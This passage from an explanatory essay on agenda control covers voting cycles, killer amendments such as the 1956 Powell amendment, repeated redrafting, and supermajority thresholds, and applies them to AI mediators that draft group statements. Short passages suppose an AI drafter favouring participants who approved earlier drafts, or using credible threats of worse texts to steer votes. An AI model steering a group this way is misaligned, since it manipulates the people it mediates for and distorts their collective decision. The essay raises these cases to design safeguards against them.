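A majority approved every step, yet all three residents would rather have kept the original text.

But the convener's control is fragile. After the second vote, the residents at (2, 2) and (5, 8) would both prefer (5, 4), so the plan would fail if either could propose going back to it. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is generally much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it, and concluded that plausible agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle.

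### What strategic voters can rule out

Strategic voters can avoid the worst of these results. One text covers another if it beats the other text and every text that the other beats. Here (5, 4) covers (0, 8). All three residents prefer (5, 4) to (0, 8), so any text that loses to (0, 8) also loses to (5, 4).

The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981, published in a journal in 1984) that if everyone votes strategically, an agenda can't lead to a text that the starting text "covers", meaning one that beats neither the starting text nor any text that beats it. An agenda can lead to any other text. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out exactly which texts strategic voting can produce, and there can be fewer of them than Shepsle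 and Weingast's result allows.

This rules out (0, 8) but not (9, 3), which is very close to one resident's ideal. The convener can put (5, 4) against (9, 3) first, and then the winner against (5, 1). The resident at (5, 8) likes (5, 4) best of the three but knows it would lose to (5, 1), which they like least. They therefore vote for (9, 3), which wins both votes.

How much protection this gives depends on where people's ideals lie. The texts that no other text covers make up the "uncovered set". In the seven-person example, this set contains only 5. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, explains that the set shrinks towards the centre in large groups with many people near the middle. He also reports a reanalysis of earlier voting experiments in which the set correctly predicted 93% of the results. But the set can be large if the ideals form a ring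 with nobody in the middle, and it excludes almost nothing when a group divides a fixed sum. A small panel without moderates could therefore be easy to steer.

### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried this kind of control on their own flying club, which was about to vote on how many aircraft to own and what kinds. They designed an agenda to get the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. They describe their follow-up research in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

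Plott and Levine used an agenda made up of a series of questions, each of which split the remaining options into two sets and eliminated one of the sets. To predict the votes, they assumed that people use simple rules, such as keeping the set with their favourite option, avoiding the set with their least favourite, or choosing the set that looks better on average. They tested the model on laboratory committees whose members earned different amounts depending on which option won. Different agendas generally led committees to different options, much as the model predicted. They concluded that the agenda alone can sometimes control a group's decision, but they did not yet know how widely this holds.

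A text that would beat every other head-to-head can still lose when the group votes on sets of options. Suppose the seven participants are choosing among texts at 2, 5 and 8, and each votes for the set containing their favourite. If the first vote is between 5 and the other two texts, the participants at 4, 5 and 6 choose 5 and the other four reject it. That leaves 2 and 8, although 5 would beat either by five votes to two. If the first vote is instead between 2 and the two higher texts, five participants choose the higher texts, and 5 then beats 8.

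Members may do little to punish a chair who orders votes for personal advantage. In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, some committee chairs could choose the order of a known series of yes-or-no votes. They chose orders that favoured themselves, but other members punished them only weakly, apparently because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

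### Killer amendments

A killer amendment is added to a text to make it fail. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, sets out three conditions for it to work. The original text must beat the fallback, the amended text must beat the original, and the fallback must beat the amended text. These three results form a majority cycle, so the tactic can't work when positions lie on a single line and everyone votes sincerely. In the seven-person example, the participant at 2 might try to wreck a text at 5 by amending it to 10, which would lose to the fallback at 1. But only the participant at 8 prefers 10 to 5, so the amendment would fail.

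An amendment meant to wreck a text can work by adding a second issue. Suppose the text asks for a voting age of 16, and someone proposes adding compulsory voting for everyone. If the final text fails, the group publishes nothing.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No statement | Amended text | Original text |
| 2 | Original text | No statement | Amended text |
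| 2 | Amended text | Original text | No statement |

The first three residents oppose voting at 16, but if it has to happen, they want older people to turn out too. Without the amendment, the text would pass four votes to three. The amendment passes five to two, and the amended text then fails five to two.

The two residents who want both changes could prevent this by voting against the amendment, which would then fail by four votes to three. Finocchiaro and Jenkins suggest that members of Congress sometimes can't do this, because they would struggle to explain to voters why they voted against something they support. A resident voting in secret wouldn't have that problem, but might not realise that the amended text would fail.

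The most famous possible case of a wrecking amendment is the Powell amendment of 1956. The US House of Representatives was considering federal aid for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that the amendment passed by 225 to 192. The amended bill then failed by 224 to 194.

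The political scientist William Riker explained this as a cycle among three groups, as Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) recounts. Republicans opposed the aid but supported integration, southern Democrats wanted the aid only without the amendment, and northern Democrats wanted both. These preferences match the three rows of the table, in the same order.

Critics doubt that enough southern Democrats supported the original bill. The House never voted on it without the amendment, so the votes can't settle the question. Finocchiaro and Jenkins side with Riker, citing later research on the party's private counts of how members planned to vote. These counts listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to have passed easily.

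Even if Riker was right about the votes, Powell may not have meant to wreck the bill. *The Powell Amendment*, a student newspaper article from March 1956, reported his argument that federal money should not pay for segregated schools. It also predicted that the amendment would probably kill the bill, because southern senators would block the amended bill even if the House passed it. A convener who tried to ban wrecking amendments would have to judge people's motives, and could easily ban sincere proposals.

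### How often this happens

Successful killer amendments seem to be rare in Congress. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) examined 76 amendments from the mid-1990s that people had called killers and could not attribute a bill's defeat to any of them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004. Of 134 measures that failed in a recorded final vote, only 26 had been amended in an earlier recorded vote. After studying voting patterns and contemporary accounts, they found at most five likely killers, including Powell's. Another added protections for workers to a 1974 sugar bill, which then lost Republican support.

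These counts leave out any bill that leaders kept off the floor for fear of a killer amendment. House leaders also limit which amendments members may propose, so killer amendments could be more common on a panel that lets anyone amend a text.

Scholars disagree about how common cycles are. In the 1980s, Riker argued that cycles and manipulation make the results of voting arbitrary. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, re-examined the supposed historical examples and replied that these problems are too rare, mild or fixable to undermine democracy. The review essay *Can Populism Be Defended?* finds his case powerful on the evidence but less convincing on the theory.

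Data on elections mostly support Mackie. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, found a cycle in only one of 253 elections across 59 countries. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and all but two had a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head. Cycles are more common in some other kinds of data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found such a winner in 86% of all its elections, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities.

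Elections are an imperfect guide to group statements, because an election's candidates are fixed before the count, while new texts can be proposed during voting on a statement. In the killer-amendment example, there was no cycle until someone added compulsory voting. A drafter who can write new texts can look for one that creates a cycle, and has even more power if they can adapt their proposals as the votes come in.

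Discussion might make cycles less likely, and the evidence from deliberative polls mentioned earlier fits that idea. In the three-text example, if resident 3 comes to see a local trial as a small step and now ranks the texts C, B, A, all three residents' preferences become single-peaked on a line from A through B to C, and B beats both other texts. But Ingham (2013) saw neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence to expect this effect, and thought that Mackie greatly overstated the case against Riker. Mackie is also cautious about deliberation, and notes that other mechanisms might reduce cycles as well or better. A convener therefore shouldn't count on discussion to prevent cycles.

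### Choosing an order

The simplest safeguard is to publish the rule for ordering votes before anyone has seen the texts, so that the convener can't easily choose an order that favours one of them. Participants can still exploit a bad rule. For example, if the group votes on texts in the order they arrive, everyone has a reason to submit last, because the last text wins when majority preferences form a cycle and people vote sincerely.

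Closing submissions and then drawing the order at random in public would be safer. In the three-text cycle, this gives each text a one-in-three chance of winning. The result is no better on average than one the convener might have picked, but nobody controls it. A final vote between the winner and the original text would also help. In the two-question example, voters would then unanimously reject (0, 8).

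Parliaments use fixed rules for the same purpose. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) contrasts the order of precedence used in English-speaking countries with the practice in much of continental Europe, where parliaments vote on the most extreme proposal first. In the seven-person example, the group adopts the text at 5 if it votes first on the text at 2 or the text at 8, but rejects the text at 5 if it votes on that one first.

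*Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, by Kleiner and Moldovanu, extends this idea to options arranged like the branches of a tree, such as two kinds of reform that both start from the current law. Sincere and strategic voting give the same result if each vote separates one connected part of the tree from the rest and people like options less the further those options are from their favourite along the branches. Participants then don't need to work out a strategy, but someone has to decide how the texts relate to each other, and a convener could slant that decision.

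A convener can also protect a text from killer amendments, without banning them, by letting the group vote on the original if the amended text fails, before settling for no statement. In the compulsory-voting example, the original would then pass by four votes to three. But people who could accept an amended text might vote it down to get the original back.

The alternative is to ask participants to rank every version at once, including the fallback. The convener can then compare each pair of texts without choosing an order, and anyone can check whether one text beats all the others. If there is a cycle, the group still needs a rule for picking a winner, and it should choose that rule before seeing the rankings. Few participants would want to rank forty drafts, so someone may have to shorten the list first, and a biased convener could use that step to leave out the text at 5.

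## Repeated redrafting by the same drafter

Participants can often send back a draft they dislike, but this may achieve very little if the same drafter writes the next one. Suppose the seven participants can hold at most two votes, and they reject the first text. The second vote is then an ordinary ratification vote with the fallback at 1, so the drafter offers 9 and it passes. The participant at 5 can foresee this and gains nothing by rejecting 9 the first time, and the result would be the same with ten votes.

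Extra drafts neither help nor hurt the drafter when texts can be placed along a single line and the drafter knows what everyone wants, but they can help a great deal when texts differ on several questions. Ali and colleagues show how in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*.

### Three votes on four texts

In their model, everyone knows in advance how many votes will be held. Before each vote, the drafter proposes a replacement for the current text. The majority chooses between the two, and the winner becomes the current text for the next vote. The text that wins the last vote takes effect. The drafter chooses each proposal after seeing the earlier results and can't commit to later proposals in advance. Voters look ahead and vote for whichever option leads to the final result they prefer.

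The paper's example has four texts, which the drafter ranks w, x, y, z. The current text is z, the drafter's least favourite. The voters rank the texts as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x, each by two votes to one. But all three voters prefer z to w. If the drafter had to fix the list of proposals beforehand, foresighted voters would never let w win, because z covers w. The best outcome the drafter could get is x, by proposing x first and y second.

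A drafter who can adapt does better. At each vote, it proposes its favourite among the texts that a majority prefers to the current one. That means y, then x, then w, and all three pass. To see why, start from the last vote and work backwards:

| Votes left while z is the current text | Final text |
|---|---|
| 1 | y |
| 2 | x |
| 3 | w |

With one vote left, the drafter proposes y, and voters 2 and 3 accept it. With two left, the drafter again proposes y. Rejecting it leads to y anyway, while accepting it lets the drafter replace it with x in the last vote. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so they accept. With three left, rejecting y leads to x and accepting it leads to w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, although y is voter 1's last choice. The same two voters then pass x and then w, because in each vote the final outcome is still either w or x.

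Voters 1 and 3 would both have preferred to keep z. They could agree to reject everything, but voter 3 would want to break the agreement at the last vote, when the drafter could offer y, voter 3's favourite.

Ali and colleagues prove that the final text is the same even if the group can't replace the first text it approves. In that case, the drafter can propose w immediately, and voters 1 and 3 accept it because rejecting it would lead to x.

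### When the drafter can get everything

The paper calls a problem "manipulable" if, for every text except the drafter's favourite, there is another that both the drafter and a majority strictly prefer. The drafter then never gets stuck on a less preferred text, so with enough votes it gets its favourite, or something very close to it, whatever the starting text. If there are four possible texts, three votes are enough.

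If the problem isn't manipulable, the drafter can fall short of the outcome it wants most. Suppose a majority preferred x to both w and z, and w to y. The drafter would end up with x however many rounds of voting there were. It could get w if it could credibly threaten to offer only y after a rejection. But once the voters had rejected w, the drafter would rather offer x, so they wouldn't believe the threat.

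Whether the drafter can get stuck depends on how many separate questions the text takes positions on. With one question, where positions lie on a line, the drafter can't improve on any text between the median and its own ideal, which is why the seven participants stop at 9. With two questions, the drafter can still get stuck if its ideal lies outside the area spanned by the participants' ideals. With three or more, the problem is almost always manipulable, at least if people judge texts by straight-line distance.

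A small sideways change to any text leaves the drafter almost exactly as far from its ideal as before. With three questions, the possible sideways changes form a plane, and a majority will almost always like at least one of them. The drafter can combine that change with a small step towards its ideal, so that both it and the majority gain. With two questions, the sideways changes form only a line, and there may be no majority for moving either way along it.

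A drafter working on one or two questions can therefore benefit from adding a third, even one on which it already has what it wants. In the voting-age example, this might be a paragraph on school visits to the council that nobody had asked to change. The theorem for separate questions doesn't guarantee that three votes are enough, though, so a drafter with only a few attempts might get only part of the change it wants. The drafter's task is easier when the group is dividing money, because whenever a voter gets something, the drafter can take that voter's share and give everyone else a little more. Under majority rule, three votes are enough for the drafter to take everything.

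### Whether people look ahead that far

The bargaining experiments by Agranov and colleagues suggest that people struggle with this kind of reasoning. Some of their games had up to three rounds, with a different proposer in each. In theory, the first proposer should often get all the money, because the second proposer would leave out a member with a strong position later, so that member can expect little if the first offer fails. In practice, first proposers in the three-round games got less than half on average, and their share fell with each added round. When students at Irvine knew the order of proposers and bought one partner's vote, they chose the partner who was weak in theory only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

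These experiments don't directly test a drafter who writes every text. A lack of foresight also doesn't always protect voters. In the example with four texts, voters who compared only the two texts in front of them would pass y, x and w in the same order. If the first text to pass were final, they would compare every proposal with z and accept only y, so short-sighted voters are safer when approval ends the process.

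### Deadlines and open-ended revision

The drafter's power also depends on voting eventually ending. Diermeier and Fong (2010) study a drafter who can reopen an approved decision at any time in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*. In their example, three members divide ten indivisible units, and the current division is (3, 3, 4). Member 1 writes every proposal and also votes, so he or she needs only one other vote. Members accept a proposal when they are indifferent.

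| Number of votes | Final division |
|---|---|
| One | (7, 3, 0) |
| Exactly two | (10, 0, 0) |
| No limit | (4, 3, 3) |

With one vote, member 1 takes everything from member 3 and leaves member 2 no worse off. The second row follows from the same backwards reasoning, though it isn't part of their example. Rejecting the first proposal would lead to (7, 3, 0), which gives member 3 nothing, so member 3 has no reason to oppose a plan that ends with member 1 taking all ten units.

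With no limit on redrafting, member 2 rejects (7, 3, 0) because, once it passed, member 1 would propose (10, 0, 0) and member 3 would lose nothing by accepting. Member 2 therefore protects member 3's share in order to keep their own. Member 1 would be better off promising never to reopen the decision.

Ali and colleagues find a similar effect in their own example. If voting continues until the drafter leaves the text alone or loses a vote, the process moves from z to y. It stops there because the voters know that moving on to x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w. They prove more generally that, in this kind of model, the drafter never does worse with a fixed number of votes above one than with a single vote, and never does better than with a single vote if the number is unlimited.

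A drafter therefore has a reason to invent a deadline, perhaps by declaring a crisis or tying the text to something urgent. The deadline can work even if the drafter announces it late. When a group is dividing money, announcing it three votes ahead restores the drafter's full power.

Open-ended revision has limits as a safeguard. It restrains the drafter because an approved text can be reopened, so a process that stops at the first approval may not have the same effect. Diermeier and Fong also say their results depend critically on options coming in separate steps, although the steps can be small. Open-ended revision doesn't protect the seven participants on one line. After passing 9, they have no reason to fear a further move to 10, because a majority would reject it. The participant at 5 therefore still accepts 9.

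### What the drafter learns from a rejection

A drafter who doesn't know what people want can learn from their votes. Suppose the pivotal participant's ideal is either 4 or 6, and the drafter thinks there is an 80% chance that it is 6. The fallback is still 1. The participant will accept 10 if their ideal is 6, but nothing above 7 if it is 4. With a single vote, the drafter's best proposal is 10, which gives an average result of 8.2, including the 20% chance that the proposal fails and the result is 1.

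If the drafter can try again, a participant at 6 has a reason to pretend to be at 4, because rejecting 10 might bring an offer of 7, only 1 point from their real position. When waiting does little harm, a drafter who concedes more after each rejection ends up with about 7 whether the participant is at 6 or 4, so sending the draft back works as participants would hope.

But Ali, Kartik and Kleiner show that the drafter may have a way round this, which they call leapfrogging. The drafter first offers 2, which is further from its own ideal than necessary. A participant whose ideal is 4 accepts, expecting something much worse next. A participant whose ideal is 6 rejects it, since 2 and 10 are equally far away. The drafter now knows that the participant's ideal is 6 and can insist on 10. The average result is 8.4, slightly better for the drafter than with a single vote. A modest first draft is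 therefore weak evidence that the drafter wants to compromise.

Their general model has several possible equilibria, some of which favour the drafter while others largely remove its advantage. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Oregon's school boards mostly conceded little after losing a vote.

A group's preferences aren't necessarily harder to infer than one person's. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a drafter facing a committee whose members each have some private information about which policy would suit them. If their information is equally good and a text needs at least two votes, the drafter can sometimes do as well as if it knew everything, but this best case requires nearly perfect information and patience. Evdokimov also finds that requiring more votes can sometimes help the drafter, because it limits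 the later offers that voters can expect.

### Rewarding supporters in the next vote

A drafter who will write several texts can also use the later ones to win votes on the earlier ones. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) describes a drafter who proposes two successive spending plans to three legislators. Each plan costs a dollar, which the legislators pay in equal shares. The drafter keeps the whole first dollar and promises a third of the second to each of two legislators, chosen from those who supported the first plan.

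If the other two are voting yes, a legislator who votes no can't stop the first plan and loses the chance of a share in the second, so all three vote for the first plan. Ignoring any discount for delay, each loses 44 cents on average over the two votes, while rejecting both plans would have cost them nothing. The drafter ends up with $1.33.

This equilibrium depends on nobody's vote being decisive. But if the drafter gives each legislator about 17 cents of the first dollar, voting yes is best even for a legislator whose vote decides the result. The threat of exclusion also doesn't have to be certain, because even a small chance of it matters to someone whose vote doesn't affect the result.

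Dahm and Glazer give an example from the US Senate. James Buckley tried to remove 44 public works projects from a bill at the committee stage. The members voted down all of his amendments but cut the projects in his home state.

Secret ballots may not prevent this. If some legislators might be replaced between the votes, the drafter can threaten to favour newcomers unless the first vote is unanimous. That threat wouldn't work on a panel with fixed membership. Requiring unanimity in the second vote stops the drafter from leaving anyone out. Legislators who expect to face many such votes can also agree to reject exploitative plans, if they care enough about the future.

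A group statement has few prominent places, so a drafter producing a series of statements could reward its supporters by putting their priorities first in the next one, even though there is usually no money to hand out. An AI drafter could do this without anyone planning it, for example if it were instructed to give more weight to "constructive" participants and counted people who had approved earlier drafts as constructive.

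### AI mediators that revise after feedback

An AI mediator meets several of the conditions for the drafter's strongest result. It writes every draft and can adapt each one to the responses. Sessions usually have a fixed end, and a long statement can easily cover three questions.

Other conditions often don't hold. Participants using the Habermas Machine criticise drafts but don't hold a binding majority vote between each new draft and the previous one. If only the final text goes to a binding majority vote, the drafter faces a single ratification vote, though with better information about what will pass. A mediator that seeks only broad approval also has no particular text to steer towards, unless its convener gives it one.

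Asking participants after every revision whether they prefer the new version could therefore make things worse, even though it seems to give them more control, because it creates the series of votes that led from z to w. Software may also be able to make a credible threat to follow a rejected text with a worse one, which the drafter in the model can't do. If the software's published instructions fix how it will respond to each vote, participants have more reason to believe the threat.

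The simplest safeguard is a last vote between the final draft and the original fallback, with no redrafting afterwards. In the example with four texts, only y beats z, so the drafter could get no further than y. In the division of ten units, member 1 could get no more than 7. This vote limits the drafter's advantage to what a single vote would allow, but doesn't remove it.

Changing the drafter between votes can limit a drafter's power more than having the same person redraft. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) study texts whose positions fall on a single line, with a new drafter drawn at random from the group for each vote. If a drafter whose ideal is 8 passed a text at 8, the next drafter might replace it with 2, so offering the median is safer. In their model, the group often reaches the median in two votes. The order of drafters matters more when there is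 money or other benefits to distribute. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, find that the last proposer can then be effectively a dictator, so a convener who replaces the first drafter but reserves the last draft for an ally gives up little power.

Leaving the number of rounds open is harder to arrange. Participants would need the right to keep voting on changes to an approved text, without knowing which round will be the last. A convener could draw lots after each vote to decide whether to stop, with only a small chance of stopping each time. That might suit an online consultation lasting several weeks, but participants in a one-day panel know that voting must end that day.

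The convener can also limit what the drafter learns by removing names from the critiques and withholding individual votes. This would make it harder for the drafter to reward supporters or find the pivotal participant, but it would also prevent a neutral drafter from knowing whether five complaints came from five people or from one.

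## Supermajority and consensus thresholds

A convener can also limit a drafter's power by requiring more votes. In the seven-person example, with the fallback at 1, the drafter can pass a text at 9 because four votes are enough and the participant at 5 supplies the fourth. If the text needs five votes, the drafter also needs the participant at 4, who accepts nothing beyond 7.

In general, when a text needs *q* votes, the pivotal participant is the one with the *q*-th highest ideal. Here that ideal is 9 − *q*, so with the fallback at *s* the furthest text that passes is

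2(9 − *q*) − *s*.

Each extra vote lowers it by two points. In the table, "total gain" is the sum of how much closer the text is to each of the seven ideals than the fallback is.

| Votes needed | Pivotal participant | Text with fallback at 1 | People it leaves worse off | Total gain | Text with fallback at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 16 | No change |
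| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 | No change |

A six-vote threshold brings the drafter to the median, 5, only because the fallback is at 1. Raising the threshold moves the text towards the fallback, even past the median. Unanimity moves it to 3, which would lose to 5 by four votes to two. Even a well-meaning drafter who wanted 5 could pass nothing beyond 3 under unanimity. With the fallback at 3, a six-vote rule allows no change, although five of the seven members would accept a text at 5.

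A high threshold can also protect a slanted fallback. Suppose last year's statement, at 8, stays in force until the group replaces it, and this year's drafter wants a statement at 5. If replacing it takes four or five votes, the drafter's statement passes. If it takes six, the drafter can get no lower than 6, and under unanimity the participant at 8 blocks any change. A convener who likes an existing text can therefore entrench it by raising the threshold for replacing it.

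Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, finds that a supermajority rule similarly shifts the power to choose from the median voter to more extreme voters. In the model, a committee has only two options and keeps voting until one gets enough votes, though delay makes its members worse off.

### Protecting the minority

People usually defend high thresholds because they protect those who would otherwise lose. In the example, the number of people worse off than at the fallback falls from three to none as the threshold rises. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, by Miller and Vanberg, sets out the classic version of this argument, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made in 1962. Buchanan and Tullock imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future disputes they would be on. This person weighs the harm that other people's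 decisions might do them against the time and effort of reaching agreement. As the threshold rises, the harm shrinks, disappearing under unanimity, while the effort grows, partly because anyone with a veto can hold out for a better deal. The combined burden is lowest at a threshold somewhere between one vote and all of them.

*Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2017) cites several later writers who favour supermajorities for similar reasons. Some argue that spending laws should need a supermajority because special interests push for such laws. A drafter who wants 10 resembles a special interest in this respect. Kwiek adds that a simple majority ignores how strongly people feel. This is how a text at 9 can pass even though the seven as a group gain nothing from it.

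It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to reach a decision when the drafter can predict votes only roughly. Suppose seven people should all accept a text, but each has an independent one-in-ten chance of rejecting it anyway, perhaps over a phrase. Under unanimity, the text passes only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If the rule allows one "no", it passes 85% of the time. A convener who wants near-unanimity might do better with a rule that allows for a stray objection.

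### The 64% result

Supermajorities also help with texts that cover several questions, where every text may lose a majority vote to some other. As the threshold rises, fewer rivals can win, and at some point a text appears that nothing can beat. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how high the threshold must be to guarantee this, however people's ideals are spread. With *n* voters and *m* questions, the number of votes needed must be more than

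*n* × *m*/(*m* + 1).

For seven participants, that means five votes for two questions, six for three questions, and all seven once there are six questions or more.

Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a much lower threshold can be enough in a large group. Under two conditions, no rival can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's ideal, however many questions there are. First, for any two texts, a straight boundary must separate the people who prefer one from the people who prefer the other, as it does when everyone prefers the text closer to their own ideal. Second, opinion must form a single broad cluster, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. A bell curve qualifies, and so does an even spread over any region without dents or holes.

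The even spread shows where the number comes from. A rival to the average text wins only the people on its own side of the boundary, and the average lies on the other side. Geometry guarantees that any straight cut through the centre of such a region leaves at least (*m*/(*m* + 1))ᵐ of it on each side. The rival's share is therefore at most

1 − (*m*/(*m* + 1))ᵐ.

The limit is 50% for one question, 56% for two and 58% for three, and it approaches 63.2% as the number of questions grows. Other spreads that meet the condition can have a higher limit for the same number of questions, but it never exceeds 63.2%.

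A group split into two camps fails the second condition, and seven people are too few to form a smooth spread. The result also doesn't predict which text a drafter will propose. In the seven-person example, a five-vote rule makes every text from 4 to 6 unbeatable, and unanimity does the same for every text from 2 to 8. The group avoids cycling from text to text, but it can get stuck on whichever of these texts it adopts first. *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, which models members who propose in turn, finds that the set of texts that nobody can dislodge may instead shrink as the threshold rises.

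### Unanimity in the laboratory

Experiments on dividing money give some idea of how much a higher threshold costs the proposer. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), 101 students at Oxford played the Baron–Ferejohn game without amendments. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50, and each failed vote halved the money.

In theory, each vote costs the proposer 17% of the money in a group of three and 8% in a group of seven, rounded up to the next whole percentage. Under unanimity, the proposer must buy every other member's vote. In a group of three, that means two votes instead of the one needed for a majority, so the proposer's predicted share falls from 83% to 66%. In a group of seven, it means six votes instead of three, and the share falls from 76% to 52%.

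| Group and rule | Predicted share for proposer | Average share proposers asked for | First-round proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 83% | 40% | 88% |
| Three, unanimity | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Seven, majority | 76% | 25% | 75% |
| Seven, unanimity | 52% | 18% | 67% |

Proposers asked for less under unanimity, but their requests were already so low under majority rule that they had little room to fall. The voting rule had a larger effect on who received money. In groups of seven under majority rule, 45% of proposals gave money to only four people. Under unanimity, nearly all proposers offered every member a share, and close to two-thirds of proposers in the larger groups asked for a roughly equal share for themselves.

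Unanimity also caused more delay, because a single "no" was enough to block a proposal. In groups of seven, people other than the proposer voted "yes" 91% of the time under unanimity and 59% of the time under majority rule, but proposals still failed more often under unanimity. After accounting for what people had been offered, the researchers found no sign that unanimity made them more likely to refuse. In their earlier experiment with groups of three, where each failure cost only 10% of the money, unanimity did make people more likely to refuse, so the evidence on whether a veto makes people stubborn is mixed.

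Letting people talk changes the picture a great deal. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, studied groups of five at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which all five had to agree on how to divide 250 tokens. Theory gives the proposer 90 tokens and everyone else 40. Some groups could send each other messages before the proposal, and others couldn't. In the last five of 15 games, the results were as follows:

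| | No messages | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals that failed | 44% | 7% |
| Share of the money lost to delay | 15% | 1% |
| Proposer's average share in first proposals that passed | 64 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Equal splits among first proposals that passed | 13% | 94% |

Without messages, proposals failed more often as people gained experience. Only 6% of first proposals failed in the first game. When messages were allowed, people mostly wrote to the whole group. About 80% of the conversations about the game included an appeal to fairness, and 21% included someone lobbying for themselves.

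*Communication in multilateral bargaining* (2014) found that messages help the proposer under majority rule, because members undercut each other for a place in the majority. Under unanimity, every member's vote is needed, so members have no reason to undercut each other.

An AI mediator that questions participants one by one gives them no way to make a public appeal, so a convener who chooses a high threshold should probably also let them talk to each other. Discussion might help less than it did in the laboratory, where an equal split was an obvious thing to agree on, because a dispute about the voting age has no such answer.

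### When everyone's consent favours one person

Eraslan and Merlo show that unanimity can make the result less equal. In their model, members again take turns at random to propose, but some have more valuable projects than others, perhaps because they are better at devising them or carrying them out. For example, three members might have projects worth 0.25, 0.8 and 1. Each can propose their project, and a division of its value, only on their own turn. If the proposal fails, waiting for the next turn reduces the value of whatever follows by 5%.

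Under unanimity, the third member can refuse everything until their own turn comes. If *v* is what this strategy is worth to them, then

*v* = 0.95 × (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × *v*),

which gives *v* = 0.86. The second member's whole project is worth only 0.8, so they can't offer enough to get the third member's consent, and neither can the first. Both have to wait. When the third member's turn comes, the other two accept nothing, because they can expect nothing from refusing.

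| Rule | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes of three | 0 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

With a two-vote rule, the second member no longer needs the third member's vote. The second member can propose their own project and pass it with the vote of the first member, who still expects nothing and so needs no concessions. Unanimity gives everyone a veto, but the veto is most valuable to the person with the best project.

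The result depends on members being patient and their projects differing enough. It also involves several proposers, so it doesn't apply directly to a single drafter. It could matter if participants write their own texts and one of them, such as a councillor who can promise money for civics lessons, has something special to offer. That participant could reject every text but their own, and the others might eventually give in.

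### When a higher threshold helps the drafter

Raising the threshold can help a drafter who wants the largest possible change, if the drafter is unsure what people want and may revise a rejected text once. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, explains that a higher threshold leads the drafter to propose a smaller change in the second draft. People who want a larger change than that then have more to lose by rejecting the first draft, so they will accept a more extreme one. With a single vote on one question, raising the threshold can't help such a drafter.

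Suppose three residents know how keen they are on change, but the drafter doesn't. There is a 75% chance that they are keen, with ideals at 5, 4 and 4, and a 25% chance that they are wary, with ideals at 3, 3 and 2. The fallback is at 1, and waiting for a second draft costs almost nothing. Their acceptance limits in a single vote are then:

| | Highest limit | Second-highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
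| Keen residents | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Wary residents | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If a text needs two votes to pass, the drafter would like to offer 7 first and, if it fails, drop to 5, the most that two wary residents would accept. But keen residents can anticipate this. All three prefer 5 to 7, so they would all reject 7 and pretend to be wary. The drafter does better by insisting on 7 both times, which passes only if the residents are keen and gives an average result of 5.5.

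If the text needs all three votes, the second draft for wary residents has to be at 3. The keen resident at 5 votes for 7, because 3 and 7 are equally far away and pretending to be wary now gains nothing. The two keen residents at 4 would prefer 3, but they can't fool the drafter by themselves. A wary group would have rejected 7 unanimously, so the third resident's "yes" shows that the group is keen, and the drafter would offer 7 again. All three keen residents therefore accept 7 straight away, while wary residents reject it and then accept 3. The average result is 6, half a point better for the drafter than when the text needed only two votes.

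The model has other equilibria, and in this example the drafter's average under unanimity can be anywhere from 5.5 to 6, so the stricter rule never hurts the drafter and may help. With other numbers, a higher threshold restrains the drafter as usual. Evdokimov suggests that US states requiring 60% approval for school budgets may have higher average budgets than those requiring a simple majority, but this is a prediction from the model, not a finding.

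The drafter gains here only by seeing how each resident voted. If the drafter learned only that the first text had failed, either resident at 4 could reject 7 and expect 3 next. A convener who combines a high threshold with redrafting therefore has good reason to hide individual votes from the drafter.

### Approval within each cluster

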